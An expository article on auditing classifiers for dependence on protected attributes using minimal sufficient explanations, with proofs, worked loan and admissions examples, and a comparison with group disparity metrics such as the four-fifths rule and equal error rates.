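# Testing whether a protected attribute drives a classifier's decisions with minimal sufficient explanations

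## Classifiers, protected attributes and minimal sufficient explanations

When a bank refuses an unemployed woman a loan, she may want to know whether it did so because she is a woman. If a computer program made the decision, an auditor with access to it can work out what it would have decided about every other possible applicant, which nobody can do with a human loan officer. The auditor can then find which facts about her were enough to bring about the refusal, whatever else had been true of her. A set of facts that is enough in this sense and contains no unnecessary facts is a minimal sufficient explanation of the decision. The test is to check whether gender, race or another attribute that should not affect the decision appears in all, some or none of its minimal sufficient explanations.

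The test belongs to formal explainable AI, a branch of computer science in which researchers translate a trained model into logic and prove statements about its behaviour. Most of the work dates from 2018 or later, though the logic it uses is much older.

### The bank and its applicants

Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of a bank that has learned from its data to refuse a loan to anyone who is unemployed or a woman, so only employed men get loans. If an unemployed woman complains about being refused, the bank can truthfully answer that it would have refused her even if she had been a man. She can reply, also truthfully, that the bank refuses all women, so being a woman was already enough. The bank's rule is plainly unfair, but it is harder to say whether this particular refusal is unfair, and discussing that requires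 some definitions.

A classifier is a function that assigns a decision to every combination of feature values. A feature is a characteristic that the classifier takes as input. The bank's rule has two features, employment (employed or unemployed) and gender (man or woman). An instance is a combination with a value for every feature, so the bank's rule has four possible instances. Protected features are those on which the decision should not depend, and all others are unprotected. The auditor has to make this division by moral or legal judgement, because the mathematics does not determine it. Here gender is protected and employment is not.

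These definitions depend only on which decision a classifier gives for each input, not on how it computes that decision. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, describe a program that detects pregnancy from three medical tests. It computes a probability from the test results and answers yes if the probability passes a threshold, say 90%. Each test has two possible results, so the program is equivalent to a table with eight rows and a yes or no in each. A neural network with yes-or-no inputs is also equivalent to a table, but one far too long to write down. Numbers such as age can often be reduced to a few values as well. A decision tree in Darwiche's (2023) *Logic for Explainable AI* compares age only with 18 and 40, so age effectively has three values. Two programs with the same table have the same minimal sufficient explanations,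 however different their code.

### The definition

Take one applicant and pick out some of her feature values. The chosen values are sufficient for the decision if every instance that shares them receives the same decision. Write κ for the classifier, F for the set of all instances and v for the applicant, whose value on feature i is vᵢ. In a form close to that of Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, a set S of features is sufficient when

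∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) → κ(x) = κ(v)

The formula covers every x in F, which means every combination of feature values, even those that no applicant to the bank will ever have. A sufficient set S is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. To check this, it is enough to try leaving out one feature at a time. Adding a feature to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fewer instances then match. So if any smaller set inside S were sufficient, S would still be sufficient after losing some single feature.

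Applied to the bank, the definition gives these results:

| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Employed man | Loan | {employed, man} |
| Employed woman | Refusal | {woman} |
| Unemployed man | Refusal | {unemployed} |
| Unemployed woman | Refusal | {unemployed} and {woman} |

For the employed man, only the two facts together guarantee the loan. "Employed" alone is not enough, because the bank refuses the employed woman, and "man" alone is not enough, because it refuses the unemployed man. The employed woman has one minimal explanation, {woman}, since "woman" alone guarantees the refusal and "employed" does not. Likewise, the unemployed man's only minimal explanation is {unemployed}. The unemployed woman has two, {unemployed} and {woman}, since each fact alone guarantees the refusal. The pair {unemployed, woman} is also sufficient for her refusal, but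 it is not minimal, because either fact can be removed.

The bank makes the same decision about the employed woman and the unemployed man for entirely different reasons. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) point out that this can happen with any classifier, but that two applicants who share an explanation must receive the same decision.

A minimal sufficient explanation describes how the classifier behaves, and it need not make sense as a description of the world. Darwiche gives the example of a neural network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, that correctly classified a 256-pixel image of a zero. Three white pixels were a minimal sufficient explanation for that decision. The network classifies any image with white pixels in those three places as a zero, even an image of random specks. No person would give three pixels as a reason for calling something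 a zero, but the explanation is useful to an auditor, who needs to know what the classifier does even when a sensible person would decide differently.

The same definition works for features with more than two values, but the explanations can be narrower than necessary. In another of Darwiche's examples, a classifier makes a positive decision about a patient, Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. Her explanations are {diabetes, overweight} and {diabetes, blood type A}. Diabetes with blood type B would also have been sufficient for the decision, but an explanation includes only the values she has. A more general version of the definition allows conditions such as "type A or B". Each standard explanation can be obtained from a general one by substituting the person's own values, so the same features appear in both versions. An auditor who only wants to know whether a protected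 feature appears can therefore use the simpler, standard version.

### One explanation or very many

Every decision has at least one minimal sufficient explanation. Darwiche and Hirth prove this from the properties of logical formulas, but a simpler argument also works. The set of all facts the classifier takes in about a person is sufficient, because only one instance matches it. We can go through these facts one by one and drop each fact whose removal leaves the set sufficient. The number of features is finite, so the process ends, and none of the remaining facts can be dropped. If a bank refuses everybody, all the facts are dropped and the explanation is the empty set, because the decision doesn't depend on anything about the applicant.

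The explanation an auditor finds can depend on the order in which they try to drop attributes. For the unemployed woman, an auditor who tries to drop "woman" first ends with {unemployed}, and one who tries to drop "unemployed" first ends with {woman}. A bank required to give her one explanation could therefore truthfully give {unemployed} and never mention gender, which is what she wanted to know about. This is why the test covers the whole collection of explanations.

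Explanations of the same decision can also differ in length. Shih and colleagues construct a university admissions classifier with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time application, a pass in the entrance exam and a good grade average. A student with all four gets in, and the decision has three explanations:

- work experience and good grades;
- work experience, first-time application and the exam;
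- first-time application, the exam and good grades.

The last two have three elements each and are still minimal, because dropping any one element would leave a set that some rejected applicant also matches. An explanation is minimal when no element can be removed, even if a shorter explanation exists. The exam and the first-time application appear only in the longer explanations, so an auditor who looked only at the shortest one would conclude that neither played any part. If either were a protected feature, the audit would miss it.

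Papers use "minimal" in different senses. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes "subset-minimal" explanations, from which no feature can be dropped, from "cardinally minimal" ones, which have the fewest features. Every cardinally minimal explanation is also subset-minimal, but the reverse is not always true. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) reserves "minimal sufficient reason" for sufficient reasons with the fewest features. Here, "minimal" always means subset-minimal.

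The number of minimal sufficient explanations can grow very fast, which makes them hard to survey. Suppose a lender has twenty requirements and an applicant can meet each with either of two documents, such as a payslip or a tax return for the first and a passport or an identity card for the second. An applicant who brings all forty documents gets the loan. A minimal sufficient explanation of that decision picks one document for each requirement, so there are 2²⁰ explanations, a little over a million, and each further requirement doubles the number. They all have twenty elements, so considering only the shortest would not reduce the number.

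Learned classifiers behave similarly. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from 16 votes in the US House of Representatives whether a member was a Republican or a Democrat. For one Republican they found 30 explanations, and the two shortest contained nine votes each. Audemard and colleagues counted 482,185,073,664 explanations for a single image of a handwritten digit, and some of these had little in common with one another. Their classifier was a decision tree. The path of yes-or-no questions that leads to a decision in such a tree is often not minimal, although people usually consider decision trees easy to understand because they can follow that path. In the small tree they use to recognise one genus of orchid, the path for one flower includes all four features, but two of them (fragrant flowers and a particular growth habit) are enough to guarantee the result.

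Listing every explanation is therefore often impractical. Audemard and colleagues proposed instead identifying the necessary features, which appear in every explanation, and the relevant features, which appear in at least one. For decision trees, a computer can find both sets quickly without listing the explanations.

### Where the idea and its three names come from

In the 1950s the philosopher W. V. Quine, and later Edward McCluskey, worked on reducing logical formulas to their simplest form. Their basic tool was the prime implicant. An implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, and it is prime if no condition can be dropped without losing that guarantee. The bank's refusals have two prime implicants, "unemployed" and "woman", and its approvals have one, "employed and man". *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*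 (2021) turns prime implicants into explanations by requiring that they also be true of the person in question. "Unemployed" is a prime implicant of refusal, but it does not explain why an employed woman was refused. Matching the three prime implicants against the four applicants reproduces the table above.

Artificial intelligence researchers first used prime implicants to diagnose faulty machines. In *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1992) used them to define a "kernel diagnosis", a minimal statement about which components of a device are healthy and which are faulty, such that any state of the device compatible with the statement is also compatible with its observed behaviour. This closely resembles the loan case, with components in place of features and observed behaviour in place of a decision.

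Shih and colleagues applied the notion to the decisions of learned classifiers under the name "PI-explanation", for prime implicant. In the same year, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) reached it through abduction in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it, as a doctor reasons from symptoms to a disease. They treated the classifier, written as logical constraints, as the background theory, the decision as the observation, and the person's feature values as the available hypotheses. An "abductive explanation" is then a minimal set of hypotheses that entails the decision, and they noted that this is also a prime implicant. Their method was not tied to one type of model, and they tested it on neural networks. Darwiche and Hirth introduced the name "sufficient reason" to set the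 notion beside others, such as the "complete reason", which joins all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or".

The extended version of that work, *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2022), treats all three names as equivalent. All three remain in use, probably because each belongs to a larger set of terms that its users would also have to give up. "Abductive" explanations, which answer "why?", are paired with "contrastive" ones, which answer "why not something else?", while "sufficient" reasons are paired with complete and necessary ones. The 2026 paper on counterfactual explanations keeps "abductive" and lists the other two as alternatives. Definitions also vary between papers, so it helps to check each one. Bassan and colleagues, for instance, call any sufficient set a sufficient reason, even if it isn't minimal.

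### How an explanation differs from an importance score

The more familiar way to explain a decision is to score each feature by how much it contributed. Suppose the bank changed its rule to refuse only applicants who are both unemployed and women. The unemployed woman would still be refused. Her employment and gender play exactly symmetrical roles under both rules, so any score that treats like features alike must give them equal weight each time. The minimal sufficient explanations differ, however. Under the old rule, {unemployed} and {woman} are separate explanations, while under the new rule the only one is {unemployed, woman}. This difference matters to her because an unemployed man would have got the loan under the new rule. A score measures a feature's share of influence, whereas a minimal sufficient explanation states a condition that guarantees the decision for every instance that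 meets it. Explanations with this guarantee can be long, as with the nine votes out of 16. Bassan and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations in the form of conditions helped people predict a model's behaviour better than scores did. However, at least one of those experiments used "anchors", conditions that hold only with high probability, so it is weaker evidence for explanations with a strict guarantee.

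## The attribute in every explanation, in some, or in none

The unemployed woman's refusal has two minimal sufficient explanations, {unemployed} and {woman}, so gender appears in one of them but not in both. To work out what this means for her and for the bank's other customers, it helps to define dependence first, without mentioning explanations. A decision is dependent if it would be different under some change of protected attributes alone. With κ for the classifier and v for the applicant, as before, the decision κ(v) is dependent when

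κ(y) ≠ κ(v) for some y that agrees with v on every unprotected feature

The bank's refusal of the employed woman is dependent, because the bank lends to employed men. Its refusal of the unemployed woman is not dependent, because it refuses unemployed men too. Darwiche and Hirth call any dependent decision "biased", even one that favours the applicant, such as admitting a student who would not have got in without coming from a rich hometown.

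Two theorems connect dependence with explanations. They were originally proved for classifiers with only yes-or-no features, but the arguments below work for features with any number of values, as long as every combination of values is possible.

### What the explanations show about one decision

The theorem about single decisions is that a decision is dependent exactly when each of its minimal sufficient explanations contains at least one protected attribute.

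The proof considers all the unprotected facts about the applicant together. They are sufficient for the decision if everyone who shares them gets the same decision. Those people differ from the applicant only in protected attributes, if at all, so the unprotected facts are sufficient exactly when the decision does not depend on the protected attributes.

If the unprotected facts are sufficient, dropping the unnecessary ones one at a time leaves a minimal explanation with no protected attribute. Conversely, if some explanation contains no protected attribute, adding the remaining unprotected facts keeps it sufficient, so the unprotected facts together are sufficient. A decision therefore has an explanation free of protected attributes exactly when it is not dependent, which is equivalent to the theorem. Ignatiev and colleagues use the same link between such an explanation and the unprotected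 facts, which makes their argument shorter than Darwiche and Hirth's original.

In the loan example, the decision for each employed applicant has only one explanation, which includes gender, so both decisions depend on gender. The two unemployed applicants share the explanation {unemployed}, so neither refusal depends on gender. Comparing men and women directly gives the same results.

### What they show about the classifier

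The other theorem is that a classifier makes at least one dependent decision if and only if at least one explanation of at least one of its decisions contains a protected attribute.

Half of this is immediate. If the classifier makes a dependent decision, that decision has an explanation, and by the previous theorem the explanation contains a protected attribute. For the other half, suppose that an explanation T of some applicant's decision contains protected attributes. We can then construct two people whom the classifier treats differently:

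1. Remove the protected attributes from T. The remaining facts are not sufficient, because T was minimal.
2. Some person z therefore matches the remaining facts and gets a different decision from the applicant.
3. Change z by substituting the applicant's own values for the protected attributes in T, and call the result y.
4. Since y matches all of T, y gets the applicant's decision. But y and z differ only in protected attributes, so the decisions about both of them are dependent.

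The bank's refusal of the unemployed woman has the explanation {woman}. Removing "woman" leaves the empty set, which is not sufficient for a refusal because the bank lends to the employed man, who is z here. Changing his gender gives the employed woman, whom the bank refuses. The explanation therefore leads to two decisions that depend on gender, the employed man's and the employed woman's, although the unemployed woman's refusal does not.

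The construction also shows who is at a disadvantage. The person y has the same protected values as the applicant and gets the same decision. So if "woman" is the only protected attribute in an explanation of a refusal, there is at least one case where the classifier refuses a woman and accepts a man with the same unprotected facts. It might still favour women over men in other cases.

Together the two theorems give three possible findings about a decision:

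| Explanations that contain a protected attribute | This decision | The classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | Would change under some change of protected attributes alone | Makes dependent decisions |
| Some but not all | Would stand | Makes dependent decisions about other people |
| None | Would stand | May or may not make dependent decisions |

The middle row is the least intuitive. Darwiche and Hirth illustrate it with a college that requires good grades and at least one of the following: passing the entrance exam, being male, or coming from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission has two explanations, {good grades, exam} and {good grades, rich hometown}. Her grades and exam result were enough, so she would have been admitted whatever her gender or hometown.

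Lisa's second explanation still proves that the college's rule is not neutral. If the hometown is removed from it, only "good grades" remains, and the college rejects some people with good grades. One of them is Nancy, a woman who failed the exam and does not come from a rich hometown. Heather differs from Nancy only in coming from a rich hometown, and the college admits her. An auditor could discover this difference in treatment from Lisa's file, even if neither Nancy nor Heather had ever applied.

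### Scott, Robin and April

Darwiche and Hirth's larger case study is another admissions classifier, in which only the hometown is protected. It admits anyone who meets at least one of these conditions:

- passed the entrance exam, is applying for the first time, and has good grades or work experience;
- passed the exam, has applied before, and comes from a rich hometown;
- has good grades, work experience and a rich hometown.

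Applicants who failed the exam therefore have no way in unless they come from a rich hometown. Three applicants, Scott, Robin and April, all passed the exam, have good grades and work experience, and get in. They differ in the other two features:

| Applicant | First application | Rich hometown | Explanations | Explanations with the hometown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | No | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Robin | Yes | Yes | 5 | 3 |
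| April | Yes | No | 2 | 0 |

Scott's four explanations all include his rich hometown, together with the exam and good grades, the exam and work experience, the exam and his earlier application, or good grades and work experience. His admission is dependent. If he had not come from a rich hometown, the classifier would have rejected him, and the only explanation would have been that he has applied before and does not come from a rich hometown.

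Two of Robin's explanations leave out the hometown. Passing the exam on a first application is enough when combined with either good grades or work experience, so Robin would be admitted without the rich hometown. The other three explanations include it. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) uses this contrast with Scott to show how an auditor can discover a biased classifier from an unbiased decision. For example, one of Robin's explanations is {exam, good grades, rich hometown}. Scott has all three attributes and is admitted, but the classifier rejects an otherwise identical applicant from an ordinary hometown, so the exam and good grades alone are not enough.

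April's two explanations are Robin's two with the hometown removed. Darwiche and Hirth point out that the hometown still appears in the logical circuit they use to represent the reasons for April's admission, but it is redundant there because neither of her explanations contains it. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether a protected attribute drives a decision just by searching a formula or program for the attribute's name. For example, a rule that lends to "employed men and employed women" mentions gender but lends to the same people as a rule that lends to the employed.

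Robin and April differ only in their hometowns, and neither admission depends on it, yet the hometown appears in three of Robin's explanations and in none of April's. It is missing from April's because an explanation can contain only facts that are true of the applicant, and coming from an ordinary hometown never helps anyone get into this college. An auditor who picked April's file would learn nothing about how the classifier treats other people, while one who picked Robin's would have proof that the hometown changes the decision for at least one applicant.

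If the decision about one person depends on the protected attribute, so does the decision about everyone else with the same unprotected facts. In that case the members of this group do not all get the same decision, so each has a counterpart in the group whom the classifier treats differently. "All" in the table therefore applies to everyone who shares the applicant's unprotected facts, while "some" and "none" can depend on which of them the auditor examines.

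### Two protected attributes together

The theorem about single decisions requires every explanation to contain a protected attribute, but not the same one each time. Bob, who applied to the same college as Lisa, shows why this matters. He has good grades, failed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. His admission has two explanations:

- {good grades, male};
- {good grades, rich hometown}.

Both explanations contain a protected attribute, so his admission depends on such attributes. It does not depend on his gender alone, because the college admits Heather, who differs from him only in being a woman. It does not depend on his hometown alone either, because the college would admit a man with his grades and exam result from anywhere. It depends on the two together, because the college rejects Nancy, who differs from him only in gender and hometown.

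Suppose one auditor checks only for discrimination by gender and another only for discrimination by hometown. The first finds the explanation {good grades, rich hometown} and correctly reports that Bob would still be admitted if he were a woman. The second finds {good grades, male} and correctly reports that he would still be admitted if he came from elsewhere. But the two reports together do not establish that Bob would be admitted if both his gender and his hometown were different.

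The same thing happens with a test based on necessary features, those that appear in every explanation. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature is necessary exactly when fixing all the other features does not guarantee the decision. Bob's only necessary feature is his good grades, so an auditor who checked each protected attribute separately would find neither necessary. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2021) describes the general pattern, in which a formula such as "(x or y) and z" can stay true when only one of x and y becomes false, but become false when both do. For applicants who failed the exam, the college's rule has this form, with "male" as x, "rich hometown" as y and "good grades" as z.

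An auditor who instead changes all the protected attributes at once can miss a biased decision. In another example adapted from Darwiche and Hirth, a college admits people with good grades if they are men from rich hometowns or women from ordinary ones. A man from a rich hometown would lose his place if only his gender or only his hometown changed, but he would keep it if both changed. An auditor has to try every combination of protected values to clear a single decision by substitution.

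An audit of the whole classifier is easier in this respect. Ignatiev and colleagues show that if any two people who differ only in protected attributes get different decisions, then some two people who differ in just one protected attribute do too. Changing the first person's protected attributes one at a time until they match the second person's must change the decision at some step, and only one attribute changes at that step. For example, changing Bob's gender gives Heather, whom the college still admits, and changing Heather's hometown gives Nancy. So an audit of one attribute at a time will find a classifier whose decisions depend on protected attributes, provided that it covers every protected attribute and every possible applicant. If it covers only people who have actually applied, Heather and Nancy may not be among them, and the audit will then find no sign that Bob's decision depends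 on a protected attribute.

### The link with contrastive explanations

Bob might also ask what would have had to be different for the college to reject him. A contrastive explanation answers this with a minimal set of features such that changing only these can change the decision. Bob's admission has two contrastive explanations, {good grades} and {male, rich hometown}. The second contains only protected attributes and shows by itself that the decision depends on them jointly, which his minimal sufficient explanations show only when considered together.

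This is an instance of a general relationship that Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. The contrastive explanations of a decision are the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every minimal sufficient explanation, and the minimal sufficient explanations are the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. The paper derives this from a result about fault diagnosis that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s, but the part needed here has a short proof.

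If a set C of features has none in common with some minimal sufficient explanation S, changing only the features in C cannot change the decision, because S stays in place and guarantees it. If C shares a feature with every minimal sufficient explanation, no such explanation lies outside C. The facts outside C are then not sufficient, because every sufficient set contains a minimal one, so some change to the features in C alone changes the decision. The sets of features that can change a decision are therefore exactly those that overlap with all its minimal sufficient explanations. The contrastive explanations are the minimal sets of this kind, meaning that no feature can be left out.

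If every minimal sufficient explanation contains a protected attribute, then changing protected attributes alone can change the decision. Leaving out the attributes not needed for that change produces a contrastive explanation made up only of protected attributes. Conversely, any such contrastive explanation shares a feature with every minimal sufficient explanation, so each of those contains a protected attribute. An auditor can therefore establish that the decision depends on protected attributes either by showing that every minimal sufficient explanation contains one or by finding a single contrastive explanation that contains nothing else.

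For Scott, that contrastive explanation is {rich hometown}. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) analyze an applicant named Luna, who has the same characteristics as Scott and is subject to an equivalent admissions rule. The other contrastive explanations of her admission are {exam, good grades}, {exam, work experience} and {earlier application, good grades, work experience}.

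Robin's contrastive explanations help explain the middle finding. Two of the five contain the hometown: {exam, rich hometown} and {first application, rich hometown}. Robin would still have been admitted from an ordinary hometown, but not if Robin had also failed the exam or applied before. In general, when a protected attribute appears in some minimal sufficient explanations and the decision is not dependent on it, changing the attribute can change the decision only if unprotected facts change too.

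There can also be far fewer contrastive explanations than minimal sufficient ones. The loan applicant with forty documents has over a million minimal sufficient explanations but only twenty contrastive ones, each consisting of the two documents that would meet the same requirement.

When a feature has more than two values, a contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to the features in it would alter the decision. Darwiche and Ji describe a college that rejects an applicant with medium grades and a failed essay. These two facts form a contrastive explanation because the college would have admitted the applicant with high grades and a passed essay, though not with low grades and a passed essay. Similarly, a decision that depends on ethnicity would have been different for at least one other ethnic group, but perhaps not for all of them.

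### One fair explanation, or only fair ones

Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation fair if it contains no protected attribute. They call a decision existentially fair if at least one of its explanations is fair, and universally fair if all of them are. By the theorem about single decisions, an existentially fair decision does not depend on the protected attribute. The refusal of the unemployed woman is existentially fair because {unemployed} is one of its explanations, but it is not universally fair because {woman} is another.

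The bank will prefer the existential standard. It can point out that its policy towards women did not change the outcome for her, since a neutral rule that refused only the unemployed would also have denied her the loan. Under the universal standard, Lisa's admission would also count as unfair, although her grades and exam would have been enough to admit anyone.

The client will prefer the universal standard. She can answer that the bank's fair explanation, her unemployment, is true, but that she would have been refused even with a job. An unemployed man who finds work can come back and get the loan, while she would be refused again. The existential standard also lets a bank defend an unfair rule whenever the applicant would be disqualified for another reason as well.

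Both arguments have some force, and they are partly about different things, since the bank is talking about the outcome in this case and the client about the rule the bank applied. The universal standard separates her from the unemployed man, whose refusal has no explanation that contains gender. This seems right, because only he could improve his position by finding work. Its result for Robin and April is harder to accept, since Robin's admission would count as unfair and April's as fair, although both would have got in from any hometown. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, think the choice between the standards should depend on the application. Which standard fits the words "because she is a woman" is a further question, since either of two facts was enough for the refusal.

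For a whole classifier, however, the choice makes no difference if all combinations of features are possible. Unawareness is the property of a classifier none of whose decisions is dependent, and it holds exactly when all decisions meet either standard. The proof goes round in a circle:

1. If every explanation of every decision is fair, then every decision has at least one fair explanation, because every decision has an explanation.
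2. If every decision has at least one fair explanation, then no decision is dependent, by the theorem about single decisions. The classifier satisfies unawareness.
3. If the classifier satisfies unawareness, then no explanation of any decision contains a protected attribute, by the theorem about classifiers. So every explanation of every decision is fair.

Ignatiev and colleagues proved that unawareness is equivalent to universal fairness, and Cooper and Bousdira proved that all three are equivalent. The three-way equivalence can fail when constraints link protected features to unprotected ones.

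The bank and its client must therefore agree on whether the bank's rule is fair, even if they disagree about her refusal. If her refusal fails the universal standard, some other decision fails the existential one. Here that decision is the refusal of the employed woman, which fails both standards.

### What one explanation leaves open

People who ask for the reasons behind a decision will often receive just one explanation. If it contains no protected attribute, they can conclude that the decision was not dependent. If it does contain one, they can conclude that the classifier makes a dependent decision about somebody. Several other conclusions are tempting but wrong:

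- The explanation leaves out gender, so the classifier ignores gender. The bank that answers {unemployed} refuses every woman who applies.
- The explanation includes a protected attribute, so that attribute made the difference. Lisa might receive {good grades, rich hometown}, but the exam would have got her in from any hometown.
- Only the protected attribute in the explanation matters. If Bob received {good grades, male}, he might think that his hometown played no part, when in fact his admission depends on his gender and hometown together.
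- Changing any fact in the explanation would change the decision. April might receive {exam, first application, good grades}. Poor grades would have done her no harm, because she has work experience, whereas failing the exam would have led to a rejection. Darwiche and Hirth proved that, with yes-or-no features, changing one fact alone is certain to reverse the decision if that fact appears in every explanation.
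- Everyone so far has received a fair explanation, so the classifier is fair. If only unemployed people have applied to the bank, it can give each of them the explanation {unemployed}. None of those refusals is dependent, and the first employed woman to apply will still not get a loan.

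## How the test differs from group disparity metrics

A group disparity metric compares outcomes or errors between groups. The bank's customers could use one to look for discrimination without asking for explanations, for example by comparing how many men and how many women got loans. The metric describes what happens to a population, while the explanation test describes how a classifier responds to facts about individuals, and the two can give opposite results.

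### The main metrics and the data they need

The simplest metrics compare approval rates. If D = 1 means approval, m means men and w means women, the approval rates are

a(m) = Pr(D = 1 | m) and a(w) = Pr(D = 1 | w)

The difference in approval rates is a(m) − a(w), and the ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one. If the difference is zero, the classifier satisfies demographic parity. US employment regulators use the ratio in the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants would have to hire at least 40% of female applicants to pass.

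The ratio of the lower group's rate to the higher group's depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a bank approves 98% of men and 96% of women, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98. But the bank then refuses 2% of men and 4% of women, so the ratio of refusal rates is 0.5.

The four-fifths rule is part of the US government's 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, as Mondaq notes. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Auditors can still calculate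 the ratio whether or not the guidelines remain in force.

Approval rates take no account of who would have repaid. Metrics based on error rates do. If Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay and Y = 0 that they would default, equal error rates require

Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, m) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, w) for y = 0 and y = 1

This compares the true positive rates (the proportions of good borrowers who get loans) when y = 1, and the false positive rates (the proportions of bad borrowers who get loans) when y = 0.

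Calibration applies to scores. A score s is calibrated between men and women if the same score goes with the same chance of the outcome:

Pr(Y = 1 | s, m) = Pr(Y = 1 | s, w) for every score s

These metrics can conflict, as they did in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of rearrest. As *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) recounts, journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The program's makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true when one group reoffends more often.

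Suppose that 50 people out of 100 in one group would reoffend, and 25 out of 100 in another. A program flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 30 reoffenders and 20 others, so its false positive rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. In the second it flags 15 reoffenders and 10 others, so the rate is 10 out of 75, or 13%. In general, if p is the proportion of a group who reoffend and v is the proportion of flagged people who do,

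false positive rate = true positive rate × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

When two groups reoffend at different rates, a classifier with the same precision (the share of flagged people who reoffend) and the same true positive rate in both groups must have different false positive rates, unless it makes no false positives or flags no reoffenders. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) studied this conflict in tools that predict reoffending. A classifier that passes one group metric may therefore have to fail another, so an auditor has to choose between the metrics before comparing any of them with the explanation test.

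The metrics also need different data. To compare approval rates, an auditor needs the decisions about a sample of people and each person's group. Error rates and calibration also require outcomes, which are harder to get because a bank, for example, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Even group membership can be hard to obtain. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to file the EEO-1 to EEO-6 workforce reports, which are a source of this data.

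The explanation test needs the classifier and a list of its protected features, but no data about a population. Ignatiev and colleagues wrote that statistical measures can hardly be studied formally because they depend on data, but Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2021) did so in *Justicia*. They translated a classifier into logic, as the explanation test does, and added the probability of each feature value in each group. Their program could then calculate approval and error rates for the whole distribution instead of estimating them from a sample. The results still depend on those probabilities, which must be supplied.

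### The loan rule with 200 applicants

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to the bank that lends only to employed men, and that 20 of each are unemployed. The bank approves 80 men and no women. The difference in approval rates is 80 percentage points and the ratio is 0, so the rule fails the four-fifths rule by the widest possible margin. The explanations divide the same applicants as follows:

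| Applicants | Number | Decision | Explanations that contain gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed men | 80 | Loan | All |
| Employed women | 80 | Refusal | All |
| Unemployed women | 20 | Refusal | Some |
| Unemployed men | 20 | Refusal | None |

The decisions about the 160 employed applicants are dependent, and the other 40 are not.

Both methods show that the rule is unequal, but only the explanations identify which applicants gender affected. Of the bank's 120 refusals, 80 depended on gender. An unemployed woman cannot tell from the approval rates alone whether she is one of the 80.

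An auditor who looks at only one error rate can miss the problem. If all the employed applicants would have repaid and none of the unemployed would, the true positive rate is 100% for men and 0% for women. But the false positive rate is 0% for both, because the bank lends to nobody who would default.

A different set of applicants would change the metrics even if the rule stayed the same. If all 200 applicants were unemployed, the bank would approve nobody, and the difference in approval rates would be zero. But {woman} would still be an explanation of each woman's refusal, so the test would still show that the rule is not neutral.

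### Two rules on which the methods disagree

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with an unbroken record of employment, which 80 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women have. Every approval has the single explanation {unbroken employment}, and every refusal has the single explanation {broken employment}. Gender appears in no explanation, and no decision depends on it. Yet the approval rates are 80% for men and 40% for women, a ratio of 0.5, well below four-fifths.

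A classifier that learns from data can accept two groups at different rates without ever receiving the protected attribute. Ghosh and colleagues describe a decision tree for health insurance that uses only fitness and income. It accepts fit people above a low income threshold and unfit people above a higher one. In their example, income rises with age and fitness falls, and the tree accepts 72% of people under 40 and 18% of people over 40. When Ghosh and colleagues gave both age groups the same average probabilities for fitness and income, the tree accepted 43% of each group, so the disparity came entirely from differences between the two populations.

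The opposite disagreement arises if a bank lends to men who own a home and to women who do not. If half of each group own a home, the bank approves 50 men and 50 women, so the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. But every decision depends on gender. The only explanation for approving a man who owns a home is {man, homeowner}, and the bank would have refused a woman who owned one.

More elaborate metrics can also miss this. Suppose half of the people in each of the four combinations of gender and home ownership would repay. The bank then approves half of the good borrowers and half of the bad ones among both men and women, and half of the people it approves in each group repay. The rule has the same approval rates, error rates and reliability of approvals for men and women, although it uses gender in every decision.

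The three rules compare as follows:

| The bank lends to | Men approved | Women approved | Ratio | Dependent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed men | 80 | 0 | 0 | 160 of 200 |
| Anyone with unbroken employment | 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 of 200 |
| Men who own a home and women who do not | 50 | 50 | 1 | 200 of 200 |

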